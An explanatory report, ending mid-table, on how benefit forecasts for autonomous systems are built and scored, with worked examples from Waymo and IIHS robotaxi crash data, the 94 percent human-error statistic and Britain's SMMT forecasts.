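# The Track Record of Benefit Forecasts for Autonomous Systems

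## How a benefit forecast is built and scored

A benefit forecast is an estimate of the good a technology will do once it is widely used. For autonomous systems (self-driving cars, drones, software that does a person's work with little supervision), the benefit is usually measured in deaths avoided, emissions avoided or working hours saved. Companies publish these forecasts when they want customers, investors or a permit. Trade bodies commission them from consultants to argue for public funding or more favorable laws. Academics also produce many, and regulators produce them because their own procedures require it.

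Benefit forecasts matter because someone has to decide whether a self-driving car may use public roads when hardly any have done so. US agencies weigh benefits and costs formally, under a manual called Circular A-4. According to the text in Yale Journal on Regulation's *Redline of 2023 OMB Draft Circular A-4* (2023), one aim of the analysis is to learn whether the benefits of an action "are likely to justify the costs". The manual dates from 2003. A new version replaced it in November 2023, and an order from the White House (2025) then directed officials to bring the old one back. People outside government argue more bluntly that if the system will save lives, whoever delays it causes deaths. That inference is the title of John Stossel's Reason column on driverless taxis, *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (2026).

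### The formula

Most forecasts of lives saved come down to four numbers, whether or not the forecaster writes them out:

lives saved per year = D × s × [1 − (1 − r)(1 + g)]

D is the number of people the activity currently kills each year. The uptake, s, is the share of that activity the system takes over. The effect per use, r, is the reduction in risk per mile (or task, or patient) compared with whatever the system replaces. The rebound, g, is the extra use the system causes, as a fraction of the use it takes over.

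The bracket comes from comparing deaths before and after the system replaces some of the miles. If the replaced miles are as dangerous as any others, they used to cause D × s deaths. Each mile now has only (1 − r) of the old risk, but there are (1 + g) times as many of them, so the system causes D × s × (1 − r)(1 + g) deaths. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the formula.

In an invented example, roads kill 1,000 people a year. A self-driving system replaces human drivers on 10 percent of the miles and halves the risk of death per mile, but its users travel 20 percent further because riding is less tiring than driving. Those miles used to account for 100 deaths a year. They now account for 100 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 60, so the system saves 40 lives. If it drove only 1 percent of the miles, it would save 4. Someone told only that the system "halves the risk of death" could easily assume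 it saves 500.

| Uptake (s) | Cut in risk (r) | Rebound (g) | Lives saved per year, if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 40 |
| 1% | 50% | 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 20% | 40% | −12 |
| 5% | 80% | 0% | 40 |

The benefit vanishes when the bracket equals zero, which happens at g = r/(1 − r). If r is 50 percent, travel on the system would have to double to erase the gain. If r is 20 percent, 25 percent more travel is enough, and any increase beyond that would increase deaths. If r is 90 percent, the extra travel would have to be nine times the original amount, so rebound is little concern. Rebound therefore mainly threatens forecasts with a modest effect per use. This concern is an old one in the field. *A Multicriteria Decision Making Approach to Study the Barriers to the Adoption* (2019) describes cuts in crashes and emissions per mile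 as likely, but warns that extra travel could nullify them.

Published estimates often use a simpler version. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019), a study of cars that brake or swerve to avoid cyclists and pedestrians, multiplies the largest possible benefit by the share of vehicles in traffic that have the system and by the probability that the driver has left it switched on. It has no rebound term, which is reasonable enough for emergency braking, since few people would take an extra trip because of it. The probability that the system is on matters because uptake, s, depends on use as well as sales, and a car with the system switched off adds nothing to it.

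The formula's weakness is the assumption that every mile is equally deadly. New systems tend to start in easy conditions, with good weather, familiar streets and low speeds. If the 10 percent of miles in the invented case had been causing only 4 percent of the deaths, the saving would be 16 lives instead of 40. The formula also leaves out the value of the extra trips to the people who take them. A forecast of emissions can use the same arithmetic, with tonnes in place of deaths. A forecast of hours of work needs more care, because an employer may want the extra tasks.

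### Safer than whom?

The effect per use depends on the human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers against which the automated system is judged. Suppose the system has 2 crashes per million miles. Against average drivers with 4, r is 50 percent. If the benchmark is instead sober, attentive drivers with 2.5, r falls to 20 percent, and the rebound that would wipe out the benefit falls from 100 percent to 25 percent. A forecast of lives saved should use the crash rate of the people who would really have been driving, including drunk drivers, but that rate is hard to find. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, wrote in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that nobody had yet offered a fully satisfactory set of metrics for the comparison, and that it was aiming at the behaviour of a "nominal safe driver".

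Before a system has run, r has to be assumed, and sometimes the assumed value is the maker's own goal. *Benefits of Advanced Air Mobility for Society and Environment* (2023), an academic forecast for air taxis in Ohio, cites Uber's aim of making such aircraft twice as safe as driving, then puts a money value on the deaths avoided. The final dollar figure alone doesn't show readers that it depends on a company's target.

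Who or what is driving also matters. Driver assistance, which is Level 2 on the industry's scale of 0 to 5, steers and controls speed while a human supervises and must be ready to take over at any moment. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves Levels 3 to 5 for features that perform the complete driving task. Driverless operation is a narrower category in which no human driver is in the vehicle. Driverless miles, which Waymo calls rider-only miles, therefore exclude those an automated car covers with an employee behind the wheel to catch its mistakes. A crash rate for driver assistance reflects the machine and the person together, so it is weak evidence of how the machine would perform alone.

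No one can calculate r from the official crash reports either. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires named companies to report certain crashes of both sorts of vehicle. But as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains, the companies need not report how many vehicles they run or how far these travel, so a firm with many crashes may simply have many cars. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the scheme as an "early-warning mechanism" for defects. That is useful, but crash counts can't test a forecast without the miles driven.

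### "By 2030" and "once nine cars in ten"

Two more invented forecasts differ only in when the benefit is due. The dated forecast is that road deaths will be 400 a year lower by 2030, and the conditional forecast is that they will be 400 a year lower once 90 percent of cars drive themselves. If self-driving cars make up 1 percent of traffic in 2030 and deaths have hardly changed, the dated forecast was wrong. The conditional forecast was neither right nor wrong, because its condition was not met, so it would be unfair to score it as a failure. It would be just as unfair for the forecaster to have presented the 400 lives to a legislature as though they were due in 2030. Turning the conditional forecast into a dated one requires an estimate of how likely the condition is to hold by a given year. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected saving from that scenario is 20 lives a year.

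Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes how the forecasting website scores conditional forecasts. Users forecast an event twice, once assuming that some other event happens and once assuming that it doesn't, and the site scores only the forecast whose assumption came true. In its example, users gave Alphabet a 56 percent chance of falling below a trillion dollars in value if the search engine Bing reached a 5 percent market share, and a 44 percent chance if it did not. If Bing falls short, the site never scores the 56 percent forecast. A forecaster who publishes only the "if" half and picks conditions that are a long way off can therefore avoid ever being proved wrong.

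Economists have the same difficulty with the growth forecasts that central banks routinely make by assuming a particular path for interest rates. *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions* notes that little work had been done on how to evaluate such forecasts.

Climate science has a partial way to judge a forecast's model separately from its inputs. A projection of warming rests on a model of how temperature responds to greenhouse gases and on a guess about future emissions, which the modeller has no special ability to predict. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues checked 17 old projections in two ways. When they compared the projected temperatures with those that followed, 10 of the 17 were consistent with observation. When they instead compared the warming per unit of forcing (the effect of greenhouse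 gases and other factors on the Earth's energy balance), 14 were. Most of the models had the mechanism right, and some of those had made inaccurate projections because their inputs were wrong.

The same method works for a self-driving car. One can measure r on whatever miles the cars have driven, even if uptake is far from what the forecaster assumed. But Hausfather and colleagues found that their ratio, which assumes a linear response, became unreliable for a scenario whose forcing was very different from what occurred. Similarly, cars that share the road almost entirely with human drivers may not have the same r as cars that mostly meet each other, so a good result at 1 percent uptake is only some evidence for a forecast about 90 percent uptake.

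### What would have happened anyway

To estimate how many lives a system saved, analysts compare the deaths that occurred with the number that would have occurred without it. Nobody can observe that second number (the counterfactual), so estimating it is itself a kind of forecast. Regulators are used to making such estimates. The EPA (2017), the US environmental agency, defines a baseline as the "best assessment of the world absent the proposed regulation", and the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) found that the 2003 Circular A-4 and its proposed replacement both encouraged agencies to forecast such a world. The Mercatus Center points out that even a retrospective review cannot reveal a regulation's actual effects without the relevant counterfactual.

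American road deaths show how badly a simple before-and-after count can mislead. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) reports about 36,640 deaths in 2025, down from 39,254 the year before, even though Americans drove 0.9 percent more miles. If the invented system drove 1 percent of those miles at half the risk, with a 20 percent rebound, it would prevent about 147 deaths a year. The total fell by about 2,600 in that one year, so nobody could detect the system's effect from the total alone.

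Measuring the change in road deaths over a longer period is no better. Deaths fell by 14 percent between 2022 and 2025, so a company that launched a useless device in 2022 and promised a 14 percent fall would now seem to have been right. Between 2019 and 2021, a period that included the first two years of the pandemic, deaths rose by 19 percent, so a device that went on sale in 2019 and saved 1,000 people a year would have seemed harmful. Scoring a forecast requires a comparison with human drivers on similar roads in the same years or, for a tool that people use at work, with similar workers who did not have it.

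### Four questions for every case

A single verdict of "right" or "wrong" hides most of what one would like to know. The last row of the table above shows why. A forecaster who expected 10 percent uptake, half the risk and a 20 percent rebound, and who got 5 percent, a fifth of the risk and no rebound, would hit the predicted 40 lives exactly while being wrong about all three. (This does happen. Several of the 1970s climate models responded too strongly to greenhouse gases but left out everything except carbon dioxide, and came out with about the right temperature.) So it is better to put four questions to each forecast, and any of the answers may be that things went better than the forecaster expected:

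1. Was the effect per use right? This needs a measured rate for the system and a fair benchmark.
2. Was the uptake right? This means the share of miles, tasks or patients that the system really handled in the forecast year.
3. Was the rebound right? Many forecasts contain no figure for it, which amounts to a forecast of zero.
4. Was the date right? If the predicted level came late, how late? A saving of 40 lives a year that arrives seven years behind schedule is 280 lives that somebody had already counted.

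With enough forecasts, one can also check calibration, the match between how confident forecasters are and how often they are right. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) defines it as the absence of systematic deviations between forecasts and observations. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events an 80 percent chance, about 80 percent of them happen. When forecasts are single numbers without probabilities, a weaker check is to gather all the forecasts of about 40 lives saved and see whether the outcomes average about 40.

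That check depends on which forecasts one gathers, and the famous ones are not a random sample. People remember forecasts that were bold or failed spectacularly, and soon forget modest ones that came true. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulation to show how misleading this kind of selection can be. One forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information, and another has the same information but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over all 10,000 cases, their average errors are 0.64 and 2.51 respectively. Over the most extreme 5 percent of outcomes, the kind that make the news, the biased forecaster has the smaller average error, 1.16 against 1.35. The paper also cites Philip Tetlock's 2005 finding that experts who got more media attention were less accurate.

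Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring every available case. No complete list of forecasts exists for self-driving cars, drones and AI tools, so the hit rate among well-known forecasts is not an estimate of how often benefit forecasts in general come true. It helps to choose cases by what the forecaster predicted, or by how much weight the prediction carried at the time, and never by how it turned out. Lerch and colleagues show that choosing cases by outcome can make a skilled forecaster look incompetent, while choosing them by forecast is harmless.

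## Driverless taxis and the forecast of fewer road deaths

The best-known American forecasts of lives saved by driverless cars date from about 2013, when hardly anyone outside a test programme had ridden in one. Much of the early optimism rested on a single government statistic. By mid-2026, Waymo's taxis had covered more than 271 million miles with no human driver, which is enough to measure how much safer each mile is but still too little to measure the effect on deaths.

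### Where the 94 percent came from

For years, NHTSA said on its website that the promise of automated vehicles stemmed from "one critical and tragic fact", that human error causes 94 percent of serious crashes. Vice quoted the passage and objected that this was not a fact. Elaine Chao, then Secretary of Transportation, went further in a federal policy document on self-driving cars, blaming human error for 94 percent of fatal crashes. Popular Science traced her figure to NHTSA's research.

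The figure appears in NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page note about a survey from 2005 to 2007. Investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes and recorded a "critical reason" for each, meaning the last failure in the chain of events leading to it. After weighting the sample to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide, NHTSA assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94 percent of them, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the surroundings (ice, glare and so on) in 2 percent. Officials had earlier used 93 percent. Stanford CIS (2013), a law school research centre, thought that number probably came from the same survey, but noted that the survey's report doesn't contain it.

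In the same note, NHTSA warned readers not to mistake the critical reason for the cause. Suppose a driver comes around an icy bend, sees a stopped truck too late and slides into it. An investigator might well record "too fast for conditions", which counts as a driver's error. Grit on the road, a warning sign or automatic brakes could each have prevented the crash. But investigators normally chose one critical reason per crash, so when they attributed it to the driver, the percentages didn't reflect any contribution from the road or the car. They also didn't inspect the vehicles in detail, and mostly found faults visible from outside, such as bad tires.

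The 94 percent figure isn't an estimate of r, the reduction in risk per mile, because even if drivers did cause that share of crashes, removing the driver wouldn't necessarily prevent them. In the survey, 41 percent of driver errors were failures to notice something in time, and 33 percent were bad decisions, such as misjudging a gap. Software can make the same kinds of error. On the other hand, r could in principle exceed 94 percent, since a car that brakes quickly may avoid a crash that somebody else's burst tire would have caused.

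In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator, called the statistic dangerous because it relieved everyone but drivers of responsibility. TTNews' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reports that NHTSA promised to change its wording. In Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), Homendy explained that her investigators look at the vehicle, the road and the regulator as well as the road user.

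### The forecast of 21,700 lives

*Preparing a Nation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fagnant and Kockelman, 2013), written for the Eno Center, a US transport think tank, made the most explicit of the early forecasts. It estimated that automated cars would save 1,100 American lives a year at 10 percent of the market, 9,600 at 50 percent and 21,700 at 90 percent.

Fagnant and Kockelman's main assumption was that the cars would get safer as they spread. At a 10 percent share, they would be 50 percent safer than other cars. They reasoned that over 40 percent of fatal crashes involve alcohol, drugs, distraction or fatigue, which don't affect a computer, and that a computer would also run fewer red lights. They expected the cars to be 90 percent safer at a 90 percent share, because the technology would have improved, cars would communicate with one another, and human error would nearly have vanished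 as a primary cause of crashes. For that last step they relied on the claim that human error is the main factor behind over 90 percent of crashes, so their largest number has the same weakness as the 94 percent figure.

They also assumed that each automated car would travel further than an ordinary one, by 20 percent at first and 10 percent later. All of this fits the formula from the previous section, with D at about 32,400 deaths a year:

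| Share of cars (s) | Cut in risk (r) | Extra travel (g) | Formula gives | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 1,300 | 1,100 |
| 50% | 75% | 15% | 11,500 | 9,600 |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 25,900 | 21,700 |

The published figures are about a sixth lower in each row. Two further assumptions probably account for most of the gap. Fagnant and Kockelman assumed that pedestrians and cyclists would get only half of the benefit, because only one party to a crash with them would have the technology, and that motorcyclists would get only a quarter.

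Fagnant and Kockelman acknowledged that they left out one kind of rebound, in which automated cars use road space more efficiently, traffic flows better and people drive more. They calculated that a modest allowance for this would raise total travel by 26 percent in the 90 percent scenario. The revised journal version (Fagnant and Kockelman 2015) raised that figure to 37 percent but kept the same three totals for lives saved. Applying the 26 percent increase to the roughly 10,700 deaths that remain in the scenario would add about 2,800. That is a sizeable correction, but most of the benefit remains, as one would expect when r is as high as 90 percent.

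All three forecasts are conditional, and none of the conditions has been met. The 2013 version comes closest to giving a date where it says that such cars "may be available on the mass market by 2022 or 2025". That remark builds on a 2012 prediction by Google's co-founder Sergey Brin that Americans could experience them within five years. Fagnant and Kockelman themselves complained that the field lacked forecasts with dates and percentages.

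### A third of crashes, or nearly three quarters

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made a much more sceptical forecast in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020). Its researchers re-examined more than 5,000 case files from the survey behind the 94 percent figure. The files covered crashes that needed a tow truck and an ambulance, rather than a sample of fatal crashes as Chao's wording implied. The researchers then assumed that every vehicle drove itself, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions, and asked which of the crashes would still happen.

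Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) assumed that automated cars would avoid two groups of crashes, which together made up about a third of the total. In 23 percent of crashes the only errors were failures of perception, such as distraction or a blocked view, and in another 10 percent a driver was drunk, drugged, ill or asleep. The other two thirds involved wrong predictions about other road users, poor decisions or clumsy manoeuvres, or were unavoidable. An automated car might repeat the human mistakes if its makers let it drive the way people do. IIHS gave the example of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test vehicle killed in Arizona in 2018. The software had trouble identifying her at the side of the road and, even after it identified her, failed to predict that she would cross.

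Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group with industry backing, replied that about 72 percent of the crashes were avoidable if the cars obeyed traffic laws. IIHS's own numbers give roughly the same total when its third is added to the 40 percent or so of crashes in which it found speeding, illegal manoeuvres and similar decisions. So the two sides largely agreed about the crash data but disagreed about what companies would build, and in particular whether a company would sell a car that would not speed even when its passenger was late. IIHS had acknowledged that its estimate depended on how the cars were designed, since it applied the figure of a third only to cars that made human choices about risk.

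Waymo programs its taxis to keep to the speed limit and requires seat belts. The figure of a third depends on a condition that these taxis don't meet, so Waymo's results can't refute it. The results are still evidence about how likely that condition was.

### The first 271 million miles

Waymo publishes its crash record alongside a human benchmark for the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The rate of crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle was also 82 percent lower, and the rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95 percent lower.

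The last figure is the least certain. It reflects about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports, and when it can't get a report in time, it marks the severity as unknown. If just six more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 84 percent, which would still be very large.

From the crash reports that NHTSA legally requires, Waymo counts every crash in which its car made contact with something, whoever was at fault. On November 16, 2026, for instance, a car travelling at speed hit a Waymo that had stopped at an intersection in Phoenix, and three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. A better driver probably could not have prevented the crash, but it will count against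 Waymo in a later release. Waymo leaves out crashes that its cars may have helped to cause without making contact, such as by stopping abruptly. It argues that police data omit such vehicles too.

IIHS did its own count using different methods. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They merged duplicates and excluded cases in which the automation was off, the car was on private land, or nothing that could reasonably be called a crash had happened. This left 736 incidents. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, "absent expensive automation sensors and prominent names printed on the sides of vehicles". They answered yes or maybe for 159 of the 736.

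Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of those 159 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with an uncertainty range of 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower. The researchers probably overstated Waymo's crash rate slightly, because they counted every "maybe" as a police-reported crash, and police had been involved in only 68 percent of the crashes coded as a definite yes.

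Teoh and Kidd acknowledge that judging severity from short and sometimes redacted descriptions is subjective. IIHS also isn't completely independent of Waymo, since the two had written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. But IIHS used a different method and reached a similar result.

| City | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's count: Waymo v. humans | Police-reportable crashes per million miles, IIHS's count: Waymo v. humans |
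|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 v. 1.95 (−71%) | 1.10 v. 4.63 (−76%) |
| San Francisco | 0.67 v. 6.71 (−90%) | 1.56 v. 2.40 (−35%) |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 v. 2.49 (−65%) | 1.16 v. 4.01 (−71%) |
| Austin | 0.52 v. 3.25 (−84%) | 3.60 v. 3.48 (+3%) |
| Atlanta | 0.81 v. 6.44 (−87%) | not covered |
| All | 0.67 v. 3.77 (−82%) | 1.28 v. 4.06 (−68%) |

The Austin result in the IIHS column rests on two crashes in about half a million miles and means very little.

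Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended only 40 percent less often, and there were so few cases that this second difference could be due to chance. The Waymo was standing still in 28 of the 64 crashes. Other people's driving therefore accounts for a large part of the remaining crashes, and that part would presumably shrink if more of the other cars were automated.

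Pedestrians have done far better than Fagnant and Kockelman expected. They assumed that people on foot would get half of the safety benefit, whereas Waymo reports 7 crashes with injured pedestrians where its benchmark predicts about 93. For cyclists it reports 9 against 65. (IIHS's smaller sample can't confirm the result for cyclists, because it contains only three such crashes.)

### Objections to the comparison

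NHTSA estimates that about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police, while Waymo has to report every one it knows of. Waymo therefore raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to account for the unreported ones. A critic could say that this makes human drivers look worse based on a national estimate that may not hold for Phoenix or San Francisco. Without the adjustment, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82 percent to about 74 percent. Waymo does not adjust the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks this way.

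Location makes a bigger difference, especially in San Francisco. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and to have more crashes. IIHS used whole urban areas, so its San Francisco figure includes Oakland and other places where Waymo didn't operate. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two injury rates for human drivers are close after adjusting for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's is still more than three times as high as IIHS's. Dense streets may really be that much more dangerous, but Waymo's 90 percent figure for San Francisco is less certain than its 71 percent for Phoenix.

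A comparison that is deliberately unfair to Waymo gives some idea of how much these choices could matter. It sets Waymo's injury rate in each city, which includes every alleged injury, against IIHS's human rate, which covers the wider area and includes only injuries that police recorded. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but Waymo's rate is 47 to 63 percent lower in the four cities. The reduction could therefore be well below 82 percent, but there probably is one.

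Some critics object to using the human average as a benchmark because it includes drunk, drowsy and reckless drivers. Philip Koopman, an engineer and prominent critic of the industry's safety claims, told Congress that people can drive better than they do now, even without automation (Koopman (2023)). Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Including the bad drivers suits a forecast of lives saved if Waymo's taxis replace them in proportion to their share of driving. They may not, since many of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober professional driver. Waymo says there is no adequate public data for comparing its cars with human-driven taxis.

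Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than people driving models from 2018 to 2021. Improvements in ordinary cars up to that point therefore reduce Waymo's advantage only slightly.

#### Freeways

Neither set of results covers freeways. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to compare, and IIHS removed freeway crashes and mileage from its human data because driverless Waymos didn't use freeways at the time. About 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas studied happened on freeways. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study took place on streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human crashes, but we can't tell how this difference affects the crash rates without mileage by speed limit. None of Waymo's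 five areas gets much snow.

The city results may not carry over to freeways. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars after several had driven into closed construction zones on freeways in San Francisco and Phoenix. The software could not recognise the closures, and every recalled car had the fault, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). In November California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that, according to the department, three of the taxis had entered construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic.

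Days later Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places where a person directs traffic. They covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault. That is consistent with its crash record, but a crash rate reflects only dangers that have already caused harm. It also matters that every car had the same fault at once, whereas a human driver's bad habit is limited to that driver.

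#### Empty cars

Driverless taxis often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured when they crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos were empty. Only 6 of those 31 crashes went beyond property damage, compared with 15 of the 33 in which the car was occupied. Teoh and colleagues accept that empty cars are one reason for the low injury rate. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82 percent, so empty seats can't explain most of the difference.

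Lives saved depend on both crashes per mile and how many miles it takes to move people, so empty miles count as rebound in the formula. The share of crashed Waymo cars that were empty suggests, but doesn't prove, that about half of Waymo's miles are empty. If so, each mile with a passenger would add an empty mile, and g would be 100 percent. With r at 82 percent, crashes per mile with a passenger would then be 64 percent lower than the human average, instead of 82 percent. Taxis with human drivers also travel empty, so this overstates the penalty for trips that would have been taxi rides anyway.

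Waymo's own rebound calculation contains an error that weakens its case. The company states that its cars prevent more than 80 percent of crashes and that driving would therefore have to increase by over 80 percent to cancel the gain. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over a given distance. Waymo's cars would have 20 over the same distance, so they would have to drive five times as far to have 100. The break-even increase is therefore 400 percent, or r/(1 − r), where r is the share of crashes prevented, here 0.8. An 80 percent increase would cancel the gain only if human drivers did all the additional driving, at the old level of risk.

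#### One company's mileage

Waymo must report its crashes, but it discloses its mileage voluntarily. An error in the mileage would affect every crash rate. However, Waymo would need to have overstated its miles about threefold to erase the IIHS result and more than fivefold to erase its own figure for injuries.

A more serious limitation is that all of these results describe Waymo, because other companies publish no comparable mileage. Cruise, its main rival at the time, had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation in the IIHS data, but outsiders can't calculate a crash rate without knowing the distance its cars drove. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Uber's programme had ended after Herzberg's death. The early forecasts were about automated cars in general, and Waymo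 is the company that survived, so its safety record is probably better than the average for all the companies that tried.

In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey similarly said that these cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### How many lives so far

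Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful one. Rough arithmetic shows the problem. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and between about 36,000 and 43,000 people have died on their roads in each recent year. At that rate 271 million miles would involve three or four deaths. The IIHS data allow a local check. Human drivers in Waymo's cities had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, which works out at about six over Waymo's distance. (This is higher partly because two or more vehicles can be involved in a single death.)

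With six fatal crashes expected, one or two crashes can change the conclusion. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, the chance of at most one fatal crash would be about 2 percent, and the chance of at most two would be about 6 percent. One fatal crash would therefore be fairly good evidence that the cars are safer, while two would fall just short of the usual 5 percent standard. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports up to December 2024, but only about one was expected by then.

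Indirect evidence comes from a simulation in which Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo was testing its own product, but the results and the measured fall in serious injuries together make a reduction in deaths likely. Even if Waymo's cars had prevented every death expected over their distance at the national rate, they would have saved three or four lives so far, which is much too few to support the claim that driverless taxis have already saved many American lives.

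The 2013 forecasts overestimated uptake. Waymo averaged about 2.8 million miles a week between the end of 2024 and June 2026, and the current figure is probably higher because it was growing quickly. At 4 million miles a week, it would drive about 208 million miles a year, or 0.0065 percent of American mileage. Human drivers would cause two or three deaths over that distance. Fagnant and Kockelman's smallest scenario, which would save 1,100 lives a year, required 12.7 million automated cars, nearly 3,000 times the number Waymo recalled in November 2026.

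Brin's prediction was only moderately late, since Waymo opened its taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, three years after the date he implied. The mass market predicted for 2022 or 2025 didn't arrive. The automation widely on sale still needs a driver who watches the road, and cars that let the driver look away, even under limited conditions, are very rare, according to IIHS.

The same forecast now looks too cautious about the safety gain per use. Fagnant and Kockelman thought that automated cars would be 50 percent safer by the time they made up a tenth of the market, and Waymo has exceeded that safety gain on city streets with a tiny fraction of that market share. If its 82 percent reduction applied to deaths and to every kind of road, which nobody has shown, the forecast's scenario of a 10 percent market share would save roughly 2,100 lives a year instead of 1,100.

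A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would have to drive about 1,500 times as much to account for a tenth of American mileage. If it doubled its mileage every year, that would take between ten and eleven years. Mark Rosekind, who ran NHTSA in the mid-2010s, was one of the officials who used the 94 percent figure to promote self-driving cars. FleetOwner's *The 94% number* reported that he nevertheless expected the cars to take 20 to 30 years to penetrate the market fully, because Americans keep their cars for so long.

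## Britain's driverless-car forecasts of 2015, 2019 and 2023

Few of the early American forecasters gave a year for the benefits they predicted, but Britain's car industry did so three times. Its trade body, the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT), published forecasts in 2015, 2019 and 2023 of what connected and self-driving vehicles would be worth to the country. A connected vehicle exchanges data with phone networks, other vehicles or roadside equipment, and may not be able to drive itself. Each time, consultants did the modelling and SMMT used the results to press the government for helpful laws and investment.

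The first forecast was KPMG's *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2015). The consultancy Frost & Sullivan built the model for the second, SMMT's *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). KPMG also worked on the third, SMMT's *Connected and Automated Mobility* (2023), which received funding from Innovate UK, a state agency.

| | 2015 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target year | 2030 | 2030 | 2040 |
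| Economic benefit per year by then | £51bn | £62bn | £66bn |
| Extra jobs | 320,000 | 420,000 | 342,000 |
| Lives saved | over 2,500 (2014–2030) | 3,900 (2019–2030) | 3,900 (2023–2040) |
| Serious accidents prevented, same periods | over 25,000 | 47,000 | 60,000 |
| Average lives saved per year | about 150 | 325 | about 217 |
| Cars that need no driver, at least in some places | 25% of British production in 2030 | 17% of new cars in 2030 | 14% of all cars in use in 2040 |

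The second and third forecasts both put the number of lives saved at 3,900, but the third had a target year ten years later. Its total covers 18 years instead of 12, so the average number of lives saved per year fell by a third. It also includes deaths prevented at work sites such as mines and farms. The match is probably a coincidence, since the consultants and their models were different, but it made a weaker forecast look like the old one. SMMT did not mention the earlier figure when it announced the new one.

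The forecasts give economic benefits per year but lives saved as a cumulative total, a difference that is easy to miss. SMMT's chief executive, Mike Hawes, gave both figures in one sentence of his foreword to the 2019 forecast. About 1,700 people die on Britain's roads each year, so the forecast of 3,900 lives saved cannot be a yearly figure. The trade publication Just Auto correctly reported it as a total for the decade. KPMG's 2015 summary was vaguer, giving 2,500 lives saved "by 2030" and stating the period only in a graphic several pages later.

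### Where the billions come from

Hawes's forewords mention lives saved prominently, but safety is a very small part of the money. The first two forecasts break down as follows, in billions of pounds a year by 2030:

| | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of time in the car, through connectivity | 20 | 25 |
| More efficient journeys | 15 | 15 |
| Cheaper insurance, running costs and parking | 5 | 6 |
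| Gains in the wider economy | 16 | 18 |
| Car makers' profits | 2 | 2 |
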